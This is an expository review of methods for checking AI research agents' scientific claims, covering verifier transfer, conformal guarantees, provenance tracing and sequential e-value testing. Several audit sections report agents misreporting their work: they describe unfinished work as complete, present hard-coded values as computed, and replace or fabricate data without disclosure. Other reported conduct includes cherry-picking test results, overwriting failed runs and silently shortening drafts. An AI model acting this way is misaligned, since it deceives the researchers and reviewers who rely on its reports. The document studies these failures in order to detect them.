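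The annotators also found many abstracts that fit none of the three labels well. One claim was that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals, and the evidence was that they prolong survival in women with gynaecological cancers. The abstract supports only a special case of the claim. The annotators checked 206 pairs of claims and evidence for such mismatches and found them in 44%. The evidence was narrower than the claim in 53 pairs, broader in 18, and about something closely related, such as a different cancer, in 20.

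Such mismatches can also look like disagreement in the literature. Most of the evidence in the collection refutes the claim that alcohol lowers the risk of cancer, but one abstract suggests that it may lower the risk of thyroid cancer. Wadden and colleagues propose that verifiers return a corrected claim, such as "teaching hospitals provide better gynaecological cancer care", along with the label.

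### Two opposite results on transfer

In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (September 2026) reported that a hallucination detector almost completely failed to transfer to another dataset. They trained DeBERTa on HaluEval, a set of correct answers and ChatGPT-written false ones. The model reached an AUROC of 0.977 on new HaluEval items but only 0.515 on SciFact, barely better than guessing, because it labelled nearly every SciFact claim as false.

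They then trained several models on 484 SciFact pairs and tested them on 106 others. One was PubMedBERT, whose original training text was biomedical.

| Model | Training for the task | AUROC on SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | HaluEval | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa | SciFact | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa | HaluEval, then SciFact | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT | SciFact | 0.808 |

PubMedBERT was also trained on SciFact, so the whole rise in AUROC from 0.515 to 0.808 should not be attributed to biomedical text. The fairer comparison is with the DeBERTa model that had the same SciFact training, which scored 0.582. With 106 test items, each AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way, so PubMedBERT's lead is probably real, but the differences between the DeBERTa models may be due to chance.

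DeBERTa may also have had too few examples to learn the task at all. On HaluEval, it learned nothing from 2,100 examples and needed about 5,300 to reach an F1 of 0.70. So its poor result after 484 SciFact pairs doesn't prove that it lacked biomedical knowledge.

HaluEval may be part of the problem. When Chundru and Biswas removed the source text from its question-answering items, DeBERTa's F1 fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. The model could evidently recognise most false answers without the source, perhaps from the way ChatGPT writes them. That does not help on SciFact, where the model has to compare scientists' claims with abstracts.

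Zheng and Lee found much better transfer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 55,000 claims about Wikipedia topics and COVID-19, using reasoning written by GPT-4o. They then had the model argue for each possible label and trained it to prefer the argument for the correct label. The table gives scores on the larger part of SciFact, which they didn't use for training. The scores are F1 averaged over the labels, times 100.

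| Verifier | Supported or not | Supported, refuted or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained for the task | 86.3 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3 8B with Reasoning-CV | 88.7 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 77.6 |
| MiniCheck-1B | 81.9 | not tested |

Training mostly helped the model separate "refuted" claims from "undecided" ones. The untrained model could already tell supported claims from the rest. The only training data with an "undecided" label were the COVID-19 claims, which are close to SciFact in subject, so the improvement is transfer between neighbouring areas of medicine.

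Whether a verifier transfers to a new field seems to depend at least as much on its training data as on the kind of model. MiniCheck-1B is small, like the classifiers that transferred poorly, but it scored 81.9 after training to check claims against documents in general. The two studies also used different measures and different SciFact items, and SciFact may have been in a language model's training text, since the dataset has been public since 2020. Separating these causes would require training both kinds of model on the same claims and testing them on a field that is new to both.

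### Checking only the most prominent condition

Even a verifier with high scores may have checked only part of each claim. Suppose the claim is that a drug lowered blood pressure in both men and women, with the larger fall in women. If the trial's table shows a larger fall in men, a verifier that stops after confirming the prominent part, that blood pressure fell, will accept a false claim.

Standard tests seldom reveal this habit because their false claims usually get something prominent wrong, such as a number or the direction of a trend. In *When Verification Fails* (April 2026), Liu, Rao and colleagues built false claims that get the prominent part right but contain an error elsewhere, often in how several facts combine. They tested eight commercial models on clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts, with about 200 claims of each kind. In every set, all eight models rejected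 a smaller share of these claims than of ordinary false claims, by 2 to 27 percentage points. The table shows the results for four of the models on charts.

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | New false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |
| o4-mini | 78.9% | 87.8% | 63.4% |

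GPT-5.4 and Claude look more careful, but they also rejected almost half of the true claims. Liu and colleagues examined this trade-off by giving Gemini different prompts. When told to accept a claim only if every condition had support, Gemini rejected more false claims but also more true ones. Its results across the prompts fell on a single trade-off curve, and Claude's result fell on the same curve. The prompts changed how much evidence Gemini required to accept a claim, while its ability to tell true claims from false ones stayed about the same.

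The difficulty seems to be in combining facts. A list of the relevant facts did not consistently help, but models did better when the list also explained how the facts fit together. Gogleva and colleagues similarly found that models could interpret experiments on simulated organisms once they were told what results to expect from each fault. In both studies, though, the help that worked supplied part of the answer.

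A verifier that checks only the conditions that look important is likely to do more damage in a new field, where it may not recognize the one that matters. For example, a verifier assessing the claim that a material "superconducts at 20 kelvin" might check the temperature and overlook the magnetic test that physicists also require.

### Three verdicts in biology, astronomy and nuclear physics

Most tests of scientific verifiers stay within medicine and computer science. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) uses 718 claims from five databases that experts maintain. Three cover molecular biology, one covers planets around other stars, and one covers long-lived excited states of atomic nuclei (isomers). The system must search the literature and decide what the field as a whole accepts.

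The verifier ProClaim labels each claim "support", "refute" or "uncertain". It extracts relevant facts from each paper, notes whether each fact supports the claim, and stores them outside the language model's prompt. A small trained network then classifies the evidence as sufficient or insufficient. If it is insufficient, ProClaim searches again.

The "uncertain" option matters because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a claim is false. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given one abstract chosen by experts, it agreed with the databases on 60.3% of the claims in two of the biology sets. With five abstracts from a simple search, agreement fell to 52.2%. In both cases it answered "refute" too often, apparently treating a lack of support as refutation.

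The next table compares ProClaim with Claude Code, a general-purpose agent that had the same search tools. Each cell gives the share of claims on which the system's answer matched the database, followed by the share it labeled uncertain. The last column shows the share a system would match by giving every claim the set's more common answer.

| Claims about | ProClaim | Claude Code | Same answer every time |
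|---|---|---|---|
| Signals between proteins | 80%, 12% | 83%, 4% | 62% |
| Molecules that bind to cell receptors | 78%, 5% | 74%, 5% | 60% |
| Gene regulation | 72%, 14% | 82%, 10% | 61% |
| Planets around other stars | 66%, 14% | 55%, 33% | 54% |
| Nuclear isomers | 52%, 36% | 22%, 65% | 91% |

Both systems did worst in nuclear physics, mostly because they declined to answer. An "uncertain" verdict is much safer for a user than a wrong one. When ProClaim did answer in this field, it was right about 81% of the time. That is unimpressive, since 77 of the 85 isomer claims are true and always answering "support" would do better.

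The field is only one reason for the drop. In the last three sets, but not the first two, Ai and colleagues removed any claim that a language model could answer from memory. They also searched PubMed, a medical index, for the biology claims but had no comparable specialist index for the other two subjects. Gene regulation is the fairest biological comparison because that set had the same filtering. ProClaim scored 72% there, only six points above its result for planets.

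The network that decides when to stop searching was trained only on SciFact-Open. In a test with 40 claims from each set, agreement was higher with the network than with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same role, at 73% against 68% for planets and 50% against 48% for isomers. Agreement for isomers was highest with Claude Haiku 4.5, at 58%. Forty claims per set are too few to rank the three. The network's inputs may help it work in new fields because they are general measures, such as how closely a paper's wording resembles the claim and whether its text appears to support it.

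### Paired evidence in SciClaimEval

*Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) reports much higher scores from a shared task at NTCIR-19, a research evaluation campaign. The organisers took claims from 180 papers in language processing, machine learning and medicine. For most claims, they supplied the original table or figure and an edited version that no longer supported the claim. The claim is the same in both cases, so its wording gives no clue to the answer.

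The main measure, pair accuracy, counts a claim only if the system judges both versions of its table correctly. Two teams reached 98.1%, but they had noticed that exactly one version in each pair must fit the claim. A system could therefore compare the two, look for the edit and choose the one that fitted better. All six top teams used this information, which is a form of leakage because a reader checking a real paper has only one version of each table. One of the two leaders also had people review some of the answers. The best system that judged each version separately scored 73.8%.

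The 24-point gap in pair accuracy makes the separate judgements look worse than they were, because a pair counts as correct only when both answers are correct. The best system that judged items separately got 86.5% of single items right, and squaring 0.865 gives 75%, close to its actual pair accuracy. The leading system, which judged items in pairs, got 98.0% of single items right, so pairing was associated with a gain of about 12 points in single-item accuracy, the more familiar measure.

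One team also tested stronger models on the development set without the pairing. Claude Fable 5 reached a pair accuracy of 74.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 70.2%. Ho and colleagues call checking a single claim an open problem, although people find most of the edits easy to spot. They plan to add physics and materials science, remove the pairing, and have systems check claims against cited papers. Currently, the task can't measure how well verifiers work outside computing and medicine.

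### More unsupported claims in the new field

A verifier can be as accurate in a new field as in the old one, yet a larger share of the claims it passes can be unsupported. Suppose a verifier correctly classifies 90% of supported claims and 90% of unsupported ones, and 5% of the agent's claims in its old field are unsupported. Out of 1,000 claims in that field, the verifier passes 855 of the 950 supported ones and 5 of the 50 unsupported ones. Unsupported claims are then about 0.6% of the 860 that pass.

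In the new field, the agent makes more mistakes, and 300 of its 1,000 claims are unsupported. The same verifier now passes 30 unsupported claims and 630 supported ones, so 4.5% of the passed claims are unsupported. If the shift also weakens the verifier, so that it catches only 60% of unsupported claims, it passes 120 of them, and the unsupported share of passed claims rises to 16%.

| Situation | Unsupported among all claims | Caught by the verifier | Unsupported among passed claims | Unsupported among flagged claims |
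|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old field | 5% | 90% | 0.6% | 32% |
| New field | 30% | 90% | 4.5% | 79% |
| New field, weaker verifier | 30% | 60% | 16% | 72% |

A user could think the verifier has improved in the new field, because most of its flags there are correct, while two out of three are false alarms in the old field. But the claims it passes are much less reliable in the new field.

It is plausible that 30% of an agent's claims are unsupported. In the study by Onweller and colleagues, factual claims in the best model's reports didn't match the cited page 23% of the time. To estimate the rate among claims the verifier passed, a team needs specialists to check a random sample of them. If they check 200 and find nine unsupported, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 8%.

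### The conformal guarantee

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed conformal factuality, a way to choose a verifier's threshold so that it comes with a guarantee. The verifier gives each claim in an answer a confidence score, and the system deletes every claim that doesn't score above the threshold.

To set the threshold, people label the claims in $n$ sample answers as correct or incorrect. For each answer $i$, the method finds $r_i$, the lowest threshold that would remove every incorrect claim. If an answer has a correct claim with a score of 0.9, an incorrect one with 0.7 and a correct one with 0.4, then $r_i$ is 0.7, which also removes the correct claim that scored 0.4.

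The method then sorts these values and uses the $k$-th smallest as the threshold for all new answers, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the error rate that the user will tolerate. The guarantee is

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is correct}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 99 labelled answers and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest value of $r$. A new answer's $r$ is unknown, but if the answer comes from the same source as the others, its $r$ is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, in which case the threshold removes all the answer's incorrect claims.

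This argument holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores lead to a high threshold that deletes most of the answer. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests with GPT-4, the method raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% for biographies and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims.

The guarantee holds only on average over all questions, so the method can do badly on hard questions if it does better on easy ones. An empty answer also counts as correct. The labels define "correct", so when experts disagree, as they do about cuprate superconductivity, the guarantee depends on which experts the team asks. The method scores each claim separately, so it can delete a step that a later claim depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to keep claims that are both correct and coherent together.

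### Why a new field breaks it

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled answers and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. A change of field violates this assumption. Suppose that 10% of answers in the old field need a higher threshold than the chosen one to remove all their incorrect claims, but 25% do in the new field, because the agent makes more mistakes there or the verifier scores incorrect claims too highly. One in four answers in the new field will then contain an incorrect claim, although the software's stated limit is still one in ten.

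Even a small change in the type of problem can push the error rate above its target. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) applies a related method to the opening steps of a model's reasoning, with a target error rate of 5%. After training and calibration on arithmetic, the error rate was 14.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. After training and calibration on GSM8K, the error rate on arithmetic stayed close to the target, but no guarantee covered either result.

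*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) shows that conformal prediction's coverage guarantee can break even within one field, if the same model runs the same task with different settings from those used in calibration. When the settings matched, coverage averaged 90.2% across eight small models, against a target of 90%. A team that updates its scaffold may therefore have to calibrate again.

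Chen and colleagues tested two other kinds of mismatch. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and filtered the output of a smaller model, correctness could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones. Putting enough false claims into the calibration data brought correctness back to the target, but many more answers then came out empty, because the verifier couldn't distinguish false claims from true ones and could meet the target only by deleting both.

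### Correcting for the shift

If only $P(x)$ has changed, a team can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new field. The weight of case $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{old}}(x_i)}.$$

If a kind of question makes up 10% of the old cases and 40% of the new ones, it gets a weight of 4. The team can estimate the weights without any labels from the new field by training a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. The method then picks the threshold from the weighted cases. It also reserves some weight for the new case, and treats that case's unknown score as infinitely bad.

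For text from a distant field, the new case's weight can be so large that the threshold becomes infinite, and a claim filter would then delete everything. To avoid this, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes the weights from numerical summaries of each question's meaning and replaces the new case's weight with the largest weight among the old cases.

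The method returns a set of options that should include the right answer 90% of the time. It was tested on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, with calibration on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. Without weighting, each of the 16 models fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several did so on more than half. Weighting raised the median for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest. It also made the sets slightly larger, and some pairs still missed the target.

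The correction can fail in very distant fields. Lin and colleagues' default setting uses only the relative sizes of the weights. If every medical question looks equally unlike physics, all the weights are equal, and the threshold is the same as it would be without the correction. The older version would have returned every option, which is useless as an answer but at least warns the user.

Weighting also can't fix concept shift, so it would carry medicine's standards of evidence into physics. Lin and colleagues prove an error bound that allows for some change, but its size depends on how verdicts and scores differ in the new field, which a team can't measure without labels.

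*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses a milder problem, in which new questions come from an unknown mixture of domains that the calibration data already cover. The method could suit an agent that works in several known fields and doesn't know which one the next question belongs to, but it offers little for a field missing from the calibration data.

For such a field, the dependable remedy is to recalibrate on answers labelled by its own specialists. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine labelled answers, because with fewer the formula points to a value beyond the end of the list. Nine is far too few in practice, because the result depends heavily on which answers the specialists happen to label. With 50 answers, a team's actual success rate has a standard deviation of about four percentage points around 90%, and with 500 the standard deviation falls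 to about 1.3 points.

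## Tracing claims to data, code and experiments

Verifiers compare a claim with existing text. When an agent runs its own analysis, the only text about the result is the agent's own paper. A checker who reads just the paper can find contradictions inside it, such as an abstract and a table that give different figures, but will miss a wrong number that the agent copied consistently.

Tracing a claim further requires a provenance record, a stored link from the claim to the passage, data, code or log that produced it. For a claim about the literature, a link to the passage is enough. For a computed result, the record has to identify the entry in the results file, the run that wrote it, the version of the code, the settings, and the version of the data, including any data the agent removed. It also has to list the runs the paper leaves out, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the agent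 reported a typical result or its luckiest one.

Some research systems already record where their results come from. According to *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), the data-to-paper system links each reported result to the code that computed it and to the underlying data. Wang, Marom and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Agents Coordinating Distributed Discovery Through Emergent Artifact Exchange*, describe a shared platform that stores results as a graph, linking each result to the ones it came from. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), human researchers used agents as assistants and fixed every experiment's plan before it ran. A script then produced each reported number from the logs, and an automatic check compared the reported numbers with the logs. Their checks caught a statistic that included cases it should have excluded, and a draft that an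 agent had shortened without telling anyone.

### From a number in the paper to the data

In a made-up example, an agent trains a model to predict when batteries will fail. The agent's paper reports an average error of 8.0% on batteries that were not in the training data. A checker traces that number back one step at a time.

| Where the checker looks | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| Table in the paper | 8.0%, labelled as the average of five runs |
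| Results file | Errors of 7.1%, 7.6%, 8.0%, 8.4% and 8.9%, which do average 8.0% |
| Log | A sixth run with an error of 14.0%, which would raise the average to 9.0% |
| Code | A random split of measurements rather than batteries, so the same battery can appear in both training and test data |
| Data | No batteries that failed in their first 50 cycles, because the agent removed them |

The paper, its table and the results file all match, and the problems first appear in the log. A program could find the missing run, and a careful programmer from any field could find the bad split. Judging whether the agent was right to remove the early failures would take a battery researcher, who would know whether they were manufacturing defects or the cases the model needs to predict.

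### Kosmos's audit

Kosmos cites a notebook or a publication for every statement in its reports. In 2025, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three of these reports and sorted them by whether they came from data analysis, the literature, or an interpretation that combined the two. Expert scientists then classified each statement as supported or refuted by doing their own analysis or literature search, without seeing Kosmos's code or the papers it cited.

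| Type of statement | Share supported |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

These percentages match 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the three reports as representative. Still, the drop is large, and one of Kosmos's analyses shows how it can happen.

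Kosmos analyzed measurements from the brains of cooled mice, from a study that was then unpublished. Its estimates of how much the 15 most affected molecules had changed were almost identical to the human researchers'. Kosmos and the researchers both concluded that the cold brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos went further and ruled out that the brains were making new nucleotides, because the amounts of raw material and product weren't correlated. But the dataset showed how much of each molecule was present at one moment, and Mitchener and colleagues point out that only measurements over time could show how fast a pathway was running. A reader who followed a link to the notebook would find a correct calculation, but would need to know biochemistry to see that it can't settle whether the brains were making new nucleotides.

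The experts didn't have Kosmos's code, so they couldn't repeat its mistakes by rerunning its notebooks. This made the audit a good test of whether the statements were true. However, the audit didn't check whether the cited notebooks supported the statements, so a true statement could cite a notebook that doesn't support it. Some "refuted" statements may also reflect a defensible choice of method that differed from the experts'.

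### Fifteen open problems

In October 2026, Lee, Kim and colleagues tested the links directly in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. They also set the conditions a good study would have to meet. An AI model drafted the detailed instructions and grading criteria, and the scientists made 112 corrections.

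Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the scientist's conditions, and internet access. The agents had no time limit, and if one stopped early, the software restarted it up to five times to review its own work. Each agent had to submit a paper, its code and its logs.

None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, which covers several things, including whether numbers match the logs and whether the code does what the paper describes. The text and code didn't match in 90 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 described unfinished work as complete. Outright cheating was rare, with only two papers presenting hard-coded values as computed results.

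| Agent | Papers that passed every integrity criterion | Papers that passed at least 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Each of the other six | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

A paper fails if it misses a single criterion. This strict rule doesn't explain why the six agents had no passes, because none of their papers reached even 90%. Missing records were the most widespread problem. In 128 submissions, the agent didn't adequately provide required files, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments, a log for each run, or a list of everything it had tried.

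An agent's own checks can miss such gaps. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included them at only one. The model then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, but that program took its list of experiments from the launcher. The second program therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. To be useful, a record of what an agent did has to be compared with a plan the agent wrote separately and beforehand.

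### The best agent as its own judge

GPT-6-Astra got the best integrity score and was also the judge. It graded every paper four times, and a criterion counted as passed only if at least three gradings agreed. Repeating the grading reduces random errors but not any preference the judge has for its own way of working.

Lee and colleagues compared the judge with the scientists, who read papers by three of the agents without knowing which agent had written each one. The judge agreed with them on all 41 judgements about whether a paper had achieved its goal. However, none of those papers came from GPT-6-Astra, and the scientists' questions were about goals, weaknesses and quality, not whether the numbers matched the logs. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the 11 passes.

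*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. Claude Opus 5.5 graded 30 of the submissions with the same criteria and passed 12 on integrity, compared with six passed by GPT-6-Astra. The table shows the average share of integrity criteria that each judge marked as failed.

| Maker of the agent | Judged by GPT-6-Astra | Judged by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
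| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Makers of open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

A judge from a rival company also found OpenAI's agents the cleanest, so GPT-6-Astra's lead is unlikely to be due only to bias. The judges differed most about Anthropic's agents. Claude may have been too lenient with them or GPT-6-Astra too strict, but with only 30 papers the difference could also be chance. The ranking of the three groups seems fairly reliable, but the number of passes depends heavily on the judge, and nobody has checked which judge's verdicts are closer to a human expert's.

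### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 211 results reported in 18 of the papers against the agents' files and found that 158 came from the right source. The agents had not invented most of the 53 that failed the check, since 47 were real numbers attached to the wrong thing. The other six were missing from the files, though some of them may have been quoted from earlier papers or calculated without being saved.

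| What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed model | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of a baseline run |
| An overhead factor of 1.57 | The time in seconds that one step took |

Searching the files for a reported number therefore misses most of these mistakes. In their samples, this search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers.

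Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label it in the results file. If $C$ is the set of words around the number and $E$ the set of words in the label, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

If the paper has eight words and the label has five, with three in common, there are ten different words in all, and the score is $3/(\sqrt{10}\sqrt{8}) \approx 0.34$, above the threshold of 0.12. The checker then changes the number's last digits to make ten decoys, and certifies the real number only if it scores higher than all of them. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", so the checker certified it. Another reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a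 configuration setting, and the checker rightly did not certify it.

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 came from the right source. But it certifies only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest are fine too, so an uncertified number is a reason to look further and not a sign of error. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the correctly sourced numbers, while the checker recognised 49%. Claude also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven. Among the numbers not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were correct.

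The checker needs no knowledge of physics or chemistry, which is an advantage in a new field. A reader who doesn't know what size of error to expect could easily mistake a standard deviation for an average, while the program only checks whether the label contains "std". This depends on agents giving their results descriptive labels. The checker also provides evidence about the best agent without relying on any language model's judgement. It certified 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers and 8–17% of those from the seven agents not made by OpenAI, though the GPT-6-Astra figure comes from only four papers.

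Having a program copy numbers from the results files into the paper, instead of having the agent retype them, would prevent most of these mistakes. It wouldn't prevent a paper from reporting 400 rounds of training when the log shows 320, or ten runs when there were nine. The judge found both of these errors.

### Reviewing the paper alone or with its logs

Journals and conferences mostly review the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured what reviewers miss as a result. They studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task of sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training.

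In some tests, researchers secretly flipped 20% of the labels in the test data, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score 80%. The AI Scientist v2 twice reported 100% because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, not because it had seen the test labels. It also replaced the data in several other runs, and its papers didn't always mention this.

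Both systems also favoured results that looked good on the test data. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate studies and swapped their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. A reader of the final paper sees one study with a good score and doesn't know about the other four.

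Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of review by having Gemini 2.5 Flash look for four flaws, with 200 projects for each. Half of the projects had the flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Flaw | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of a measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
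| Picking the best test result afterwards | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The reviewing model did no better than guessing when it was given only the paper. With the logs and code, it found 78% of the flaws but also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a flaw, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. Luo and colleagues inserted some of the flaws by hand and edited the logs to match, so flaws that arise naturally may be easier or harder to find. The model is also old now, although a newer one would have no more information about what a paper leaves out.

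A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues published *A Society of AI Scientists* in November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, spent 12 weeks writing 936 studies and reviewing one another's work. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. When agents recalculated headline findings from those files, the results supported every claim they tested.

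Their reviews of text were much less useful. One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose referees read only the manuscripts. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. While refereeing was paused, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch between code and claim in each. One program overwrote failed attempts with the right answer. Another agent then checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

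A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. The main conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 cases the referee had called major and in 24 of the 120 the referee had called minor. The referees' severity ratings were therefore somewhat informative, but an author who received a major criticism couldn't tell whether it was fatal without running the test.

Interpretation was again the weak point. Among 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was none. Times Higher Education quotes the researchers as saying that agents "frequently overstated null findings" when evaluation relied only on the manuscript text. All the research was computational. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* notes that the laboratories themselves reported how much their human staff had intervened.

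Reading logs takes people a long time. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the AI as Normal Technology team spent over a hundred hours on the logs behind two agent-written papers. The agents' journal, by contrast, paid about four cents per review. Agents could also read logs cheaply, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that a reviewing agent can share the blind spots of the agent whose work it reviews. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) uses a reviewer from a different model family. This reviewer reruns each study from its records before the author revises the paper.

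Papers written by humans are often hard to check as well. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports on a study in which agents tried to reproduce the main claims of papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34. Some of the failures may come from the agents or from missing materials, but they show that research done by humans can lack good records too.

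### Multiplying the evidence from several tests

A complete record can show that a number came from the right run of the right code, but the hypothesis it is meant to support may still be false. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes software that turns research claims into tests a computer can run, and cautions that passing them doesn't certify a claim. A pass is stronger evidence when the claim would have been unlikely to pass if it were false.

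POPPER is designed to cap the risk of accepting a false hypothesis. Huang, Jin and colleagues introduced it in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) and named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their theories. One agent identifies a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and designs a statistical test for it, and another agent runs the test. The system continues with new tests until it has strong enough evidence or stops without it.

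The null hypothesis here is that the user's hypothesis is false. Each test yields an e-value, a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if the null is true. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null, at odds that would be fair if the null were true. POPPER multiplies the e-values, as if a gambler put all the winnings from each bet into the next, and rejects the null when

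$$E_t = e_1 \times e_2 \times \cdots \times e_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will accept. For an error rate of 5%, the product has to reach 20.

This works because the bets are fair if the null is true, so a gambler who starts with one dollar can't end with more than one dollar on average. If a gambler who stops at 20 dollars got there more than 5% of the time, the average would exceed one dollar. So the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%, however many tests the agent runs. Ordinary p-values don't guarantee this when an agent keeps testing until something is significant.

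A common way to turn a p-value into an e-value is $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. Three tests with p-values of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.04 then give e-values of 5, 1 and 2.5. Their product is 12.5, which is enough to reject the null at an error rate of 10% but not at 5%. A test with a p-value of 0.64 has an e-value of about 0.63, so including such a weak result lowers the product.

Huang, Jin and colleagues tested POPPER in six domains, including biology, economics and sociology. On complex biological hypotheses, it did about as well as human scientists in a tenth of the time.

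### An ill-chosen test in an unfamiliar field

The error guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- If the hypothesis is false, then the effect that each test looks for is absent too.
- Each p-value is valid given everything the agent has already seen. An agent can't look for a pattern in the data and then "test" for it in the same data.
- The product includes every test the agent ran.

A reader can use a good log to check the order of the tests and whether any are missing. Confirming that the effect would disappear if the hypothesis were false requires knowledge of the field, which the log can't replace.

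Suppose an agent tests the hypothesis that a new material is a superconductor by checking whether its electrical resistance falls sharply when it gets cold. The p-value is 0.0001, so the e-value is 50, and POPPER would accept the hypothesis after one test. But if 30% of similar materials that don't superconduct also show such a fall, the real error rate is about 30% instead of 5%. If a second crystal gave the same result, the product of the e-values would rise to 2,500. This would be excellent evidence that the resistance falls, but the second test would add hardly any evidence that the material is a superconductor.

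An agent can also make the opposite mistake of testing for something the hypothesis doesn't predict. If the effect is absent, the guarantee still holds, but each such test typically shrinks the product by about 18%. Ten such tests would cut it to a seventh, so a true hypothesis might never reach the threshold.

POPPER has a language model rate each test's relevance before running the test. In an unfamiliar field, that model may have the same gaps in knowledge as the agent that proposed the test. Running the whole procedure on shuffled data wouldn't expose this problem either, because shuffling removes every real pattern, including the falls in resistance that have other causes.

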